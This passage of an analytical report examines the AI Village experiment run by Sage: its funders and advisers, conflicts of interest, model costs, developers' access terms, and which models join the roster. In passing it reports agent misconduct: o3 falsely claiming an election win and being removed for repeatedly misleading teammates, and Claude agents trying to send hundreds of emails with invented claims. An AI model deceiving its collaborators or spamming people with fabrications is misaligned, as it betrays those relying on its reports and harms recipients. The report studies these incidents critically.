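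Sage offers to run experiments for other researchers, which gives outsiders a direct way to choose what the agents do. By the time of Kokotajlo's pitch, Sage had completed a trial of agents with partly conflicting interests for Cooperative AI, a group interested in how AI systems cooperate. It is unclear whether the group paid for the trial.

Personal ties can also affect who benefits from a call for proposals. In 2023 Open Philanthropy cited METR's tasks as an example of work that would qualify for its call. It disclosed that Ajeya Cotra, who led the call, was married to Paul Christiano, the founder and former head of the organization where METR began. Sage's ties to its own supporters are more complicated.

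### Advisers and sympathetic helpers

Kokotajlo, Sage's adviser on the Village, co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland, one of Sage's founders and directors. It describes a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and improve very rapidly in 2027. Thomas Larsen, another donor to Sage, also co-wrote it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $2 million in 2025 for their organization, the AI Futures Project, in the same round as its grant to Sage. A commenter on Tallinn's overview of his 2024 giving thanked him for helping *AI 2027* get started.

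A small group of people who expect AI to advance quickly appears repeatedly in Sage's history, as founders, advisers, donors and recipients of the same funder's money. This makes it hard to separate a funder's influence from what Sage's own people would have done anyway. It also means few of the people closest to the project are likely to challenge its basic assumptions.

Kokotajlo's public wish list included teams of agents with conflicting goals, bank accounts for agents, agents that could rewrite their own software, and open-weight models running on their own hardware. Sage listed similar plans on its Manifund page, including independent goals for each agent and as many as 100 agents. Both lists appeared in mid-2025, so it is impossible to tell from them who had persuaded whom.

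Kokotajlo suggested that one discovery might be that OpenAI's o-series models are "significantly more power-hungry and manipulative" than Claude models over long periods. He used to work at OpenAI, and he was publicly guessing which developer's models would behave worse while serving as an adviser and donor. But he offered this as one possibility among many, and he may have been extrapolating from what he had already seen. Sage mentioned in the comments on the same pitch that o3 had wrongly announced it had won a leadership election among the agents. An expectation like Kokotajlo's leads to description bias if it affects how someone interprets o3's next false statement.

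#### Help from people who share the funders' concerns

People concerned about AI risk have also affected the experiment by helping the agents. When the agents were planning an event in San Francisco, they asked to hold it at Lighthaven, a conference venue popular with AI safety researchers. A commenter involved in the decision said that the venue had declined, partly because an event there would have felt "more fake" than one at an ordinary venue. The commenter thought that members of the AI safety community had sometimes undermined the experiment by helping the agents, and that it was more interesting if the agents had to win over people who had never heard of them.

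A member of Sage's staff mostly agreed. Sage was then trying out a chat without viewers, which would make anyone less likely to suggest such a venue. The staff member added that asking sympathetic people for help is a sensible strategy, and that it would be worth knowing when agents could think of it themselves.

This sort of help has nothing to do with anyone's grant, but it can still distort the results because it makes agents look more capable than they would among indifferent strangers. Someone worried about AI would presumably be biased in the same direction, though the helpers may only have been having fun.

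### What a renewal rewards

Sage needs its funders to give again, so it has a reason to learn what they value. Open Philanthropy has not published criteria for renewing its grant to Sage, so the best evidence of what funders value is what Sage offered donors as proof of success.

Because AI Digest is free and online, Sage can't easily measure its effect on policy. It proposed to collect anecdotes of people using or endorsing its work and to give more weight to the important ones. In a hypothetical example, a White House aide shows a chart from AI Digest to a top official, who later makes a different decision because of it. The real examples included the UK civil service using two AI Digest explainers in its training on frontier AI, and a panel for congressional staffers that watched a video of the Village.

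These measures reward reaching powerful people, and they favor material that is short, striking and easy to repeat. They don't obviously favor alarming material over reassuring material, since an official could be just as impressed by a chart showing that agents still fail at tasks such as organizing a party. But the measures wouldn't reveal errors. A misleading anecdote about an agent could count as a success if an influential person repeated it. Sage would have to rely on its own standards to avoid that, and it does say that readers' conclusions should be accurate and apply beyond the example.

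Applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund normally need a small initial grant, approved by people who share the fund's aims, before its evaluators will consider them. Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers chooses who approves these initial grants, and the approvers weigh the fund's mission and Tallinn's priorities alongside their own judgment. Sage met this requirement in both 2024 and 2025.

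The fund also gives applicants less reason to please anyone in particular, because it changes its evaluators every round and warns that past support does not guarantee future support. Sage can guess that the next evaluators will care about AI risk, but it can't know which of them will read its application or what they will think of the Village.

### Whom the reports are meant to influence

Sage has told donors that it ultimately hopes its work will lead to better decisions by policymakers and AI companies. It writes mainly for educated people interested in AI and for policy professionals, partly because advisers told it that reaching a broader audience might be the best way to affect policy in the long run.

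Its longer-term goal is to be a trusted source during an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems would speed up AI research and so improve at an accelerating rate. Sage told donors that such a period was plausibly coming, and its largest proposed budget was meant to prepare for it. AI Digest doesn't mention an intelligence explosion in its public description of itself. It promises readers "the ground truth of model capabilities" and leaves them to draw their own conclusions.

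The two descriptions are compatible. An organization can expect an intelligence explosion and still report honestly on what agents do today, and its donors need honest reports if they want to know how close such an explosion is. But a reader who sees only the public description would not learn that the people choosing the examples expect AI to transform the world soon. That expectation could lead them to treat a small success as the start of a trend and a failure as temporary.

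### Do worried funders reward alarming results?

Critics of AI safety funding think that a field funded by people who expect catastrophe will tend to produce evidence for it. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes a community in which web forums, forecasting, research and prize competitions reinforce shared beliefs. The paper predates the Village, but Sage's overlapping founders, advisers and donors fit the description fairly well.

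The Village's results fit the criticism less well, since the agents have often failed at their goals in ways that are more comic than frightening. The San Francisco event, which 23 people attended, took place in a park because the agents had not managed to book a venue in time. Kokotajlo wrote that the agents had plenty of energy but "not enough competence".

One supporter who had followed the Village for months complained that it was "just too lovable" and left people thinking agents were mostly harmless. Another feared that the public would see agents getting lost in their own documents and conclude that the technology was a dead end. Someone who appears to be Kokotajlo replied that the first supporter had expected more of a "scary demo" than he himself had. If the Village persuaded people that powerful AI was further away, he wrote, "maybe that's correct and valuable". He was more worried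 that poor software, or agents getting in one another's way, made the models look less capable than they were.

This is good but not conclusive evidence that at least one risk-minded donor was willing to accept reassuring results. Early failures can also make later progress look more alarming. Kokotajlo's comparison with image generators depends on the early pictures being bad. Someone who watches agents run an event badly in 2025 and well a year later may be more worried than if they had seen only the second event. Counting the failures Sage reports is therefore not enough to tell whether it leans towards alarm. One would also have to check whether it reports setbacks and slow progress as readily as improvements.

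### Is a belief a conflict of interest?

Medical researchers have argued for years about whether strong beliefs should count as conflicts of interest, as financial interests do. Lisa Bero and Quinn Grundy argue in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (2016) that they should not. There is substantial evidence that commercial sponsorship biases medical research, and they think that applying the same term to every personal interest confuses the issue and makes financial conflicts harder to manage. Everyone has beliefs, and people cannot sell them or put them in a trust as they can with investments.

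Miriam Wiersma, Ian Kerridge and Wendy Lipworth (2018) disagree in *Dangers of neglecting non-financial conflicts of interest in health and medicine*. They see no meaningful conceptual difference between financial and non-financial conflicts of interest, and few practical differences. They also point out that financial and non-financial interests are often entangled.

Bero and Grundy would not count Coefficient Giving's belief that AI is dangerous as a conflict of interest. But a grant can give the group that receives it a financial interest in supporting the funder's belief. If Sage's staff thought an alarming report would improve their chances of having their grant renewed, they would have a financial reason to write one. Even the narrower definition would count that as a conflict of interest, though there is no evidence that Sage's staff think this.

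The two sides would disagree more about Kokotajlo. He gave money to the Village and has no known financial stake in its results, but he helped invent the project and published a forecast that would look more accurate if agents improved quickly. Wiersma and colleagues would have reason to call this a conflict of interest, while Bero and Grundy would call it an interest. The label matters less than disclosure, and both he and Sage have disclosed the main facts. Excluding him for believing that AI is dangerous would make little sense, since a donor who believed it was harmless would also have an opinion to defend.

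Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz are harder cases because each has invested in Anthropic while fearing AI. These two motives don't necessarily cancel out, even though an investor might want agents to look safe and a worried funder might want them to look dangerous. A report that made AI agents in general look alarming, but Claude the best behaved of them, would suit both motives.

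## How experimenters get access to models, and on what terms

Sage can run the AI Village with the same access as any paying customer. No known public record shows a developer giving Sage credits or early access, and in mid-2025 the Village's models cost only about $3,000 a month to run. That bill has probably grown several-fold since then, because the Village has more agents and runs for longer, so free or discounted use would now be worth much more to Sage. METR also studies models that the public can't buy, so it depends on developers for access to them.

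### The paid API

The simplest way to get access to a model is to pay for it. Researchers can open an account and send requests to Claude without contacting Anthropic first, according to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* OpenAI and Google also sell access to their models this way. Customers must follow the developer's usage policy, and the developer can suspend those who break it.

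OpenAI has extra rules for showing a model's output in public, which matter to an experiment that anyone can watch live. Its *Sharing & publication policy* permits livestreaming, but customers must review every output before or during the stream and make it unmistakable that an AI produced it. Sage can hardly be reviewing every output, since Binksmith has acknowledged that its staff miss much of what the agents do. The policy appears to date from the time of GPT-3, which is the model named in its sample disclosure, and nothing suggests that OpenAI has ever applied it to the Village. Still, when an experimenter can't realistically follow a rule, the developer can cite that rule if it ever wants to act against the experiment.

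OpenAI welcomes research on its API, and its policy doesn't require researchers to get approval before publishing. But under the policy, OpenAI may take "appropriate actions" to protect its users in response to publications about security or misuse.

### Credits

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each give some researchers free API use. The table compares their programs, based on OpenAI's application page and *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, Anthropic's description of its program, and Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research*.

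| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Researchers at academic and other research organizations, including nonprofits | Researchers working on AI safety and alignment | Researchers at academic institutions and academic research organizations |
| Usual grant | Up to $1,000 | $1,000, rarely more | Amount not stated, plus higher rate limits |
| Models | Public models only | Public models only | Gemini models on the API |
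| Applications reviewed | Every three months | Monthly | Monthly |
| How credits can end | After 12 months, or if OpenAI suspends the account | If Anthropic acts against the account under its usage policy | At Google's discretion |

A rate limit caps how many requests a customer can send in a given time. It can slow down a large experiment even when the experimenters have enough money.

Developers choose which research to support. Anthropic limits its program to safety and alignment topics it considers high priority. It sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week and doesn't reply to applicants it rejects. OpenAI checks whether a proposal fits its research priorities, and asks anyone applying for more credits to describe their progress. A researcher who wants more credits might therefore hesitate to embarrass OpenAI, though $1,000 is a weak incentive.

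The standard grants are also tiny compared with what the Village spends. At the June 2026 rate, $1,000 would have run it for about two weekdays. Sage appears to be eligible for OpenAI's program and possibly for Anthropic's, but probably not for Google's. The credits Sage hoped for on Manifund, to run the Village around the clock, would have been about 500 times the usual grant, so it would have had to negotiate a special arrangement.

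Two other programs are of little use to Sage. Anthropic gives credits to academic and nonprofit scientists for research topics it considers high priority, again without access to nonpublic models. In July 2026 OpenAI offered 100,000 academic researchers free use of its most advanced models through 2027, and let each invite four collaborators from the same institution, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). OpenAI's offer doesn't suit Sage, which is not an academic institution and whose software needs the API rather than ChatGPT.

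### Standing free access

METR has a more generous arrangement. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given it access and free tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. METR said in a fundraising post that several developers let it use their models for research even when it isn't evaluating anything for them.

METR gave this free access as an example of its own "conflicting incentives", which is fair. It takes no payment from developers for evaluations, but free tokens save it money it would otherwise have to raise. It hasn't published how much the tokens are worth, what it agreed to in return, or how much notice a developer must give before ending the free access. Readers therefore can't tell whether one developer is much more generous than another.

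METR could probably survive without the discount by using some of its donations to buy ordinary API access. The nonpublic models and information that developers also provide would be much harder to replace, which gives developers more leverage over METR than the price of the tokens would suggest.

### Early access

Some researchers can use models before the public can. In December 2024 OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for access to forthcoming models, including o3-mini. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) restricted the researchers to safety research and barred them from sharing their access or using the outputs to train another model. OpenAI could read their prompts and the model's replies to enforce the terms, and could withdraw any feature without notice. Researchers did not have to give feedback, but if they did, OpenAI could use it however it liked.

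These terms don't require researchers to praise the model or show OpenAI a draft. But early access is only useful for the few weeks or months before the model comes out, so a researcher who wants it again will need another invitation. A developer could stop inviting a critic without breaking any agreement or giving a reason.

The Village has little need for early access. Sage's policy is to add frontier models when they come out, which it can do through the public API. An unreleased model would also fit badly in an experiment that broadcasts nearly everything the agents do. Early access could still help Sage prepare its software for a new model and publish results sooner.

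### Internal models and unedited reasoning

Experimenters have the closest access when they can study models inside a company, sometimes with information about the models' training or the full text of their reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but developers often give API customers only a summary of it, or nothing, partly because competitors could train their own models on the full text. Without that text, an outside experimenter may be unable to tell whether an agent's false statement was a mistake or deliberate. Sage's transcripts can include only the reasoning that each developer's API returns, and the amount varies by developer.

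Anthropic reserves nonpublic models for what it calls "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships", and excludes them from its credits program. METR has taken part in pilot risk assessments with five developers. The terms for this kind of access are mostly private, but METR has published an outline of the precautions it takes, last updated in February 2026:

- Only researchers working on a model's evaluation can use the model or see its output.
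- Staff refer to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and avoid naming its developer even when talking to colleagues who know.
- Each evaluation has a secret copy of METR's software, which only the people working on that evaluation can open.
- New employees practice answering awkward questions in mock interviews.
- Staff must not use nonpublic information when they comment on a developer.

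METR also controls which devices can log in, monitors its systems for intruders and has outside experts test its security. Sage, which had three staff in 2025, would struggle to do all this, and secrecy on this scale would defeat the purpose of a public village.

The precautions protect developers' secrets, and developers probably wouldn't share unreleased models without them. Because of these precautions, METR's staff may know things about a model that they can't tell the public. For example, METR tells staff to avoid sweeping statements, such as that no developer is close to having a certain ability, except in official communications. This rule applies to every developer, so it isn't evidence of favoritism.

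### What it costs to run the Village

Sage's dependence on developers' generosity can be estimated from what it spends on models. In mid-2025, when four agents ran for two hours each weekday, Binksmith put the cost at about $3,000 a month, in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Village*, a podcast episode. That works out at about $17 per agent-hour, meaning one agent running for one hour. (The host suggested $500 an hour for the whole Village, but this was an arithmetic slip. The correct figure is about $70.)

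By June 2026 the Village cost about $10,000 a month, including the agents' computers and other infrastructure. Its fifteen agents each ran for 20 hours a week, or about 1,300 agent-hours a month in total, so each agent-hour cost roughly $7.70. Both monthly figures are rough, but the cost of an agent-hour seems to have fallen by more than half in a year. In the interview, which took place just after OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80%, Binksmith said that models kept getting cheaper.

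At that rate, the 27 agents Kozobarich counted in August, running for eight hours a day, would cost about $36,000 a month. The table shows what share of Sage's spending on AI Digest would go to running the Village if everything else still cost $750,000 a year, as in the 2025 Continuation budget.

| Period | Agents and hours | Agent-hours a year | Cost a year | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
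| Mid-2025 | 4 agents, 2 hours per weekday | 2,080 | $36,000 | 5% |
| June 2026 | 15 agents, 4 hours per weekday | 15,600 | $120,000 | 14% |
| August 2026 | 27 agents, 8 hours per weekday | 56,160 | $432,000 (estimate) | 37% |
| Hypothetical | 27 agents, around the clock | 236,520 | $1.8 million (estimate) | 71% |

In 2025, Sage depended on grants mainly to pay its staff. Running models, including those in AI Digest's other demos, took about 6% of the Continuation budget. If a developer had refused to give credits, Sage would only have had to postpone its plan for longer hours.

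By August 2026 models were probably a major expense for Sage, though staff and other costs were probably still larger. Running all 27 agents around the clock would make models its largest expense by far, and free use from a developer would then be worth more than most of its grants.

#### How reliable is the 2026 estimate?

The estimate for August could be far too high or too low. The AI Village newsletter still gave a cost of $10,000 a month after the Village moved to eight hours a day. But the same text still referred to 20 hours a week and "over 15" agents, so Sage had probably not updated the figure. If the $10,000 figure was correct, the cost of an agent-hour had fallen to about $2.14 within a couple of months.

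A fall that large is unlikely, but caching may have lowered some of the cost. Much of the text that the scaffold sends at each step is the same as before, and developers can store it and charge less to process it again. In September 2026 Anthropic launched a Claude model with a price of 25 cents per million tokens (short pieces of text) for reused text, down from $1.00 for Claude Fable 5, according to Smol AI (2026). Reusing 100,000 stored tokens in a step would cost 2.5 cents instead of 10. New text still cost $10 per million tokens for input and $50 for output.

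Other changes could have made the Village more expensive. Newer agents may take more actions in an hour or write longer reasoning, and the most capable models usually cost more than the ones they replace. Sage may also have hired more staff, which would reduce the models' share of its spending but not the amount it spends on them.

#### Growth without a known subsidy

Sage already runs more agent activity than it once thought it could without a large donation or credits. In *My pitch for the AI Village*, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that running four agents continuously would cost $400,000 a year, and guessed that he would stop giving to the Village once it had about that much for computing. Four agents running continuously would total 35,040 agent-hours a year. By August 2026 the Village was running at a rate of 56,160 agent-hours a year, though spread over many more agents and only during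 the working day.

Cheaper models explain part of this. At the June 2026 rate, 35,040 agent-hours would cost about $270,000 instead of $400,000. New grants, credits or both may have paid for much of the rest. Sage's public accounts of the Village don't mention credits, but that is weak evidence that it received none. Binksmith didn't say whether the $10,000 a month was before or after any discount. A tax return probably wouldn't reveal any credits either, since US charities leave donated services out of their reported contributions. Sage could settle the question by publishing what it pays each developer and what it receives free.

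Anthropic helped Sage by publicly releasing a demonstration, which Sage modified to build the agents' computer setup, as Binksmith explained to The Cognitive Revolution. Anthropic can't take back Sage's copy, so the release gives it no leverage over the experiment. But the release might have given Anthropic's Claude models an advantage if the original software suited them best. Binksmith said that Claude models were better at working out where to click, and that Sage had given the other models a tool to find buttons for them. That should have reduced any advantage, though nobody outside Sage seems to have measured how much remained.

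### Paying for compute with a grant

Whereas METR received free tokens, Epoch AI received $600,000 from Coefficient Giving in July 2026, labeled "Compute budget" in Epoch AI's list of funders. It's unclear from the list whether the money was for API fees or other computing. The same amount would cover the Village's costs for five years at the June 2026 rate, or for about 17 months at the estimated August rate.

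A grant like this lets an experimenter pay developers the normal price. A developer that disliked the results could not threaten to end a discount, though it could still close the account. But the experimenter then depends more on the funder. Sage already gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, and replacing any developer credits with a larger grant would concentrate its income further. Credits from several developers would make Sage less dependent on one source, but they would come from the companies whose models it describes. If one developer gave far more than the others, Sage could also run that developer's models for longer or in greater numbers.

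### How experimenters lose access

#### Retired models

Experimenters most often lose a model because its developer shuts it down, and the Village has already lost some of its agents this way. Sage keeps the agent's memory, which is just text, and could give it to a newer model, but the result would be a different agent with the old one's memory.

Retirement also prevents anyone from repeating an experiment with the same model. Researchers can still read Sage's transcripts, but they can't check whether a retired model would have behaved the same way with different instructions. Developers normally retire models because they have newer ones to run, so retirement doesn't imply that they want to avoid scrutiny. But unless a model is open-weight, its developer decides when outside testing of it ends.

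#### Usage rules and closed accounts

A developer can also close an experimenter's account for breaking its rules, even if the experimenter has credits. OpenAI and Anthropic apply their ordinary usage policies to researchers in their programs. Anthropic acts when an organization's rate of violations passes a threshold, and OpenAI lets researchers appeal if they think it suspended them by mistake.

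These rules work better for a researcher who chooses each prompt than for one who gives an agent a goal and leaves it alone. In the Village, the agents decide what to do next. For example, when Claude agents tried to send hundreds of emails with invented claims, nobody at Sage had told them to lie, but the requests still came from Sage's account. If the developer's automated checks had flagged the emails as spam or fraud, Sage could have lost access because of what the developer's own model did. A suspension would probably remove every agent built on that developer's models, unless Sage has several accounts.

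Nothing public suggests this has happened, and Binksmith says the Village has run every weekday since April 2025. Its usual goals, such as building websites and playing games, are also unlikely to attract attention. The risk would be greater for an experiment designed to provoke bad behavior, so experimenters might avoid the tests in which agents are most likely to do harm.

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* describes this problem in outside research generally. It found developers' policies "inconsistent, opaque, and burdensome", and concluded that well-intentioned researchers had to wait for unresponsive access programs or risk losing their accounts. The findings date from the period of GPT-4 and Claude 2, so they may be out of date, but Anthropic still doesn't reply to unsuccessful applicants.

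Anthropic makes exceptions for some researchers who try to make its models misbehave. Close collaborators of its employees can ask those employees to start an internal approval process, and Anthropic marks the collaborators' accounts if it approves. It also pays people to find certain weaknesses through a separate bug bounty program. The collaborator route is practical because an employee can vouch for the research. However, it makes permission depend on knowing someone at Anthropic, and it gives researchers who rely on it a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

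The Village relies on Google for more than Gemini, because its Claude and GPT agents also have Google accounts. Google could disrupt the whole experiment by closing those accounts. Other websites can exclude agents too. According to an AI-written summary on AI Digest's timeline, Twitter suspended Gemini's account after the agent accidentally posted its own password.

#### Models for selected partners

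Some models never become available to ordinary customers. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. Through a program called Project Glasswing, they could use it to secure their software. *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents* reported that Anthropic did the same in June, giving Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners first while the public got Claude Fable 5, a related model with filters to block dangerous uses.

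Sage could add Fable 5 through the API, but it would have needed Anthropic's permission to run either Mythos model. The Village's room for the most capable models can therefore include only those that are publicly available. Anthropic had a reasonable safety argument for the restriction, and a model that is unusually good at hacking would be a poor choice for an experiment that gives agents internet access and lets them improvise. But under the restriction, only Anthropic and the organizations it selected can observe how these models behave over weeks, and everyone else has to rely on their reports.

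Safeguards can complicate the results even for the public version. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards would send some requests to a weaker model. If that happened in the Village, an agent labeled Fable 5 might rely on the weaker model for some of its actions, and an experimenter who didn't notice the switch could attribute the weaker model's mistakes to Fable 5.

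## Which models are tested

Sage has treated Anthropic and OpenAI almost equally in choosing models for the Village. By November 22, 2026, it had run 20 models from each, and it usually added them within two days of their release. It took longer to add models from xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers. Technical obstacles explain much, but not all, of that delay.

### The rule and its exceptions

Binksmith says Sage's rule is to add every new frontier model from a "leading provider". He doesn't define "frontier model" or "leading provider", and Sage has applied both terms loosely. It has added small models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 as well as the most capable ones, and when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three versions, Sage added all three on the same day. But it never added Claude Sonnet 4, which came out alongside Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, or xAI's Grok 4.1, from November 2025.

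Claude 3 Opus is the oddest addition. Anthropic released it in March 2024, but Sage apparently didn't add it until the fall of 2026. That date is inferred from the model's place in the list of agents on AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire*, which runs from the newest arrival to the oldest. Anthropic had planned to withdraw the model from its ordinary API in January 2026, so Sage may have needed Anthropic's permission to run it. An old model is useful for comparison, but the rule didn't require Sage to add this one.

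In mid-2026, the two chat rooms limited the effect of frequent releases. Anthropic could release five models in a season and still have only one agent in the room for the best models. A company other than Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, such as xAI, could get a place there only with an open-source model. Sage has since changed the arrangement. AI Digest's *Muse Spark 1.3* reproduces the memory of Meta's agent, which in late November listed a large general room and several small ones.

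### How soon models join

The table shows how long after release Sage added each of 16 models with well-established release dates. The joining dates come from AI Digest's timeline and its profile pages for later agents, including *GPT-5.1*, *Gemini 3 Pro*, *Claude Opus 4.5*, *GPT-5.2* and *Claude Fable 5*. The release dates are the developers' launch dates.

| Model | Developer | Released | Joined | Lag in days |
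|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | Apr 14, 2025 | Apr 15 | 1 |
| o3 | OpenAI | Apr 16, 2025 | Apr 16 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | Mar 25, 2025 (experimental) | Apr 24 | 30 |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | Apr 16, 2025 | May 22 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 22, 2025 | May 23 | 1 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | Jul 9, 2025 | Aug 18 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | Aug 5, 2025 | Aug 18 | 13 |
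| GPT-5 | OpenAI | Aug 7, 2025 | Aug 18 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | Sep 29, 2025 | Sep 30 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | Oct 15, 2025 | Oct 22 | 7 |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | Nov 12, 2025 | Nov 14 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | Nov 18, 2025 | Nov 19 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | Nov 24, 2025 | Nov 25 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | Dec 1, 2025 | By Dec 12 | 11 or fewer |
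| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | Dec 11, 2025 | Dec 12 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Jun 9, 2026 | Jun 9 | 0 |

(The date for DeepSeek-V3.2 is an estimate. Programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025), in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, recorded its release on December 1, and it comes just before GPT-5.2 in the order of arrival.)

None of these models joined before its release. Two joined on release day, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. This isn't evidence of early access, because Sage can connect a model as soon as it appears on the public API. The median lag between release and joining was 1 day for Anthropic's six models and 1.5 days for OpenAI's six.

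The longer lags have more to do with the Village's size than with the developers. Until August 18, 2025, the Village had only four agents at a time, so each new model had to replace one. On that day, Sage started a new goal and added three models. Grok 4 had the longest lag of the three because it was released first. Sage had started an earlier goal on July 18, nine days after Grok 4's release, without adding the model.

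With so few cases, the lags could reveal only a large and consistent difference, such as a developer whose models always joined two weeks late. They can't distinguish one day from two, because the records don't give hours and some models reach the API later than the developer's own app. They also leave out models that Sage skipped, so a company whose models never joined would have no lag to measure, even if Sage had neglected it.

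AI Digest's profile pages, each titled with an agent's name, give joining dates for these other models in 2026:

- Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7 on April 17, Claude Opus 4.8 on May 28 and Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1.
- OpenAI: GPT-5.4 on March 16, GPT-5.5 on April 27, and GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna on July 9.
- Google: Gemini 3.1 Pro on March 9 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on September 3.
- Chinese developers: DeepSeek-V4-Pro on July 2, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on July 3 and GLM-5.3 Flash on August 28, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 on July 17.
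- xAI and Meta: Grok 4.5 on July 10 and Muse Spark 1.3 on September 3.

### The roster by developer

| Date | Agents | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI | Meta | Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2, 2025 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| September 5, 2025 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| October 30, 2025 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| August 2026 | 27 | 10 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
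| November 22, 2026 | 48 | 16 | 15 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 8 |

The September 2025 row comes from a list of teammates in one agent's memory, which AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4* reproduces. The November 2026 row counts the agents in AI Digest's list that appear to be current. Of these, 27 joined before August 28, the same number Kozobarich counted in August.

Anthropic's share peaked at 57% in the fall of 2025 and had fallen to 33% a year later. If Sage had favored Anthropic more as it grew, one would expect the share to have risen. The November list also includes 11 models that had left, including four from Anthropic and five from OpenAI, which brings each company's total to 20. Google's total is seven. Anthropic and OpenAI release more models under separate names than Google does, so adding nearly every model results in more agents from those two companies.

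The imbalance was more serious when the Village was small. On May 23, 2025, Sage added Claude Opus 4 and removed OpenAI's o4-mini, which had joined the day before, though it could have removed the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead. For the next 12 weeks, Anthropic had two of the four agents, and OpenAI and Google had one each. During that period, Claude Opus 4 won the contest to sell merchandise. Sage may have kept both Claude models because they were better at using computers, but two entrants also gave Anthropic two chances to win. Likewise, four Claude agents out of seven would produce more Claude misbehavior than one would. Comparing developers fairly requires dividing each developer's successes and incidents by the hours its agents ran.

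### Departures

The first five agents to leave the Village each made room for a new one, because the Village was limited to four agents at the time. Some later agents left once a successor had arrived. Claude Opus 4 left three weeks after Claude Opus 4.1 joined, and Gemini 3 Pro left the day Gemini 3.1 Pro arrived. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been there since April 2025, retired around the end of November 2026.

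Grok 4's departure is harder to assess. It left on October 29, 2025, after 53 days of activity, and the Village then had no xAI model for more than eight months. Sage's explanation, that Grok 4 couldn't use the tools, fits the model's record. According to AI Digest's *Grok 4*, it spent an entire day trying to delete placeholder text from a document and often repeated the same failed action dozens of times. An AI model wrote this summary, so some details may be wrong. HOL's directory entry *xAI* describes Grok 4 as accepting images and making tool calls, so it did have the necessary basic features.

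Gemini 2.5 Pro also struggled with the tools, but Sage kept it for 19 months. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* describes the model posting near-identical status messages hundreds of times and blaming its tools before checking its own work. Gemini agents also got extra instructions. Grok 4 had left before Binksmith wrote, and he mentions no extra instructions for it, so it is unclear whether Sage tried to help it the same way.

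Grok 4 may have been less useful. It carried out 58% of the requests it got from other agents, compared with 88% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though Grok 4's figure is based on only 19 requests and the two models worked in different periods. Favoritism toward Anthropic is an unlikely explanation, because Grok 4's very public failures made Claude look good, which would have given anyone who wanted to flatter Claude a reason to keep Grok 4.

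Sage has also become more tolerant of disruptive agents as the Village has grown. It removed o3 for repeatedly misleading its teammates, but DeepSeek-V3.2 was still in the Village in November 2026. That month, two other agents asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to stop posting status updates, and it posted eight more. Because the Village has several rooms, Sage can move a disruptive agent to a separate one instead of removing it.

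### Why some developers came late

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made all but one of the first 17 models in the Village, the exception being Grok 4. The first Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3.2, joined in December 2025, eight months after the Village opened. The first Meta model joined seventeen months after the opening.

Capability alone doesn't explain why Chinese models came so late. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* reports that the model, released on September 29, 2025, scored 144 on Epoch's overall index. An Anthropic model released on October 15, evidently Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 143. In Vending-Bench 2, a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending business, the DeepSeek model finished with $1,034 and the Anthropic model with $459. Sage added Haiku within a week but never added DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

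The most likely reason is that DeepSeek's models could not process images. In 2025 most of the agents' work involved looking at screenshots and clicking, so Sage had to prepare a different set of tools before a text-only model could take part. The name "Exp", for experimental, may also have discouraged Sage.

Price is a poor explanation for the choice of models, since DeepSeek's models were cheap and would have been added sooner if cost were the concern. API format probably mattered only a little. According to Binksmith, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each require slightly different technical descriptions of the same tools, so supporting another developer takes some work. But many smaller developers copy OpenAI's format to make switching easy for customers.

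Access partly explains which Meta models were tested. Sage never added Meta's open-weight Llama 4 models, which came out just after the Village opened. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), its next major model, released in April 2026, at first ran in Meta's own app and website, which an experiment that needs an API can't use. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, covered Muse Spark 1.2 on August 5, four weeks before Muse Spark 1.3 joined the Village. If version 1.2 was already available through an API, Sage passed it over for at least those four weeks.

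xAI's return was probably faster. Oxford e-Research Centre (2026) included Grok 4.5 in a roundup of recent AI news on July 15, five days after it joined the Village, so the model seems to have been new.

Several well-known developers were still missing in November 2026, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Amazon and Mistral. Sage could reasonably decide that none of them had a frontier model. But Sage hasn't published a definition of "leading provider", so nobody outside it can check whether it applied the same standard to all of them.

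### How the scaffold can favor some models

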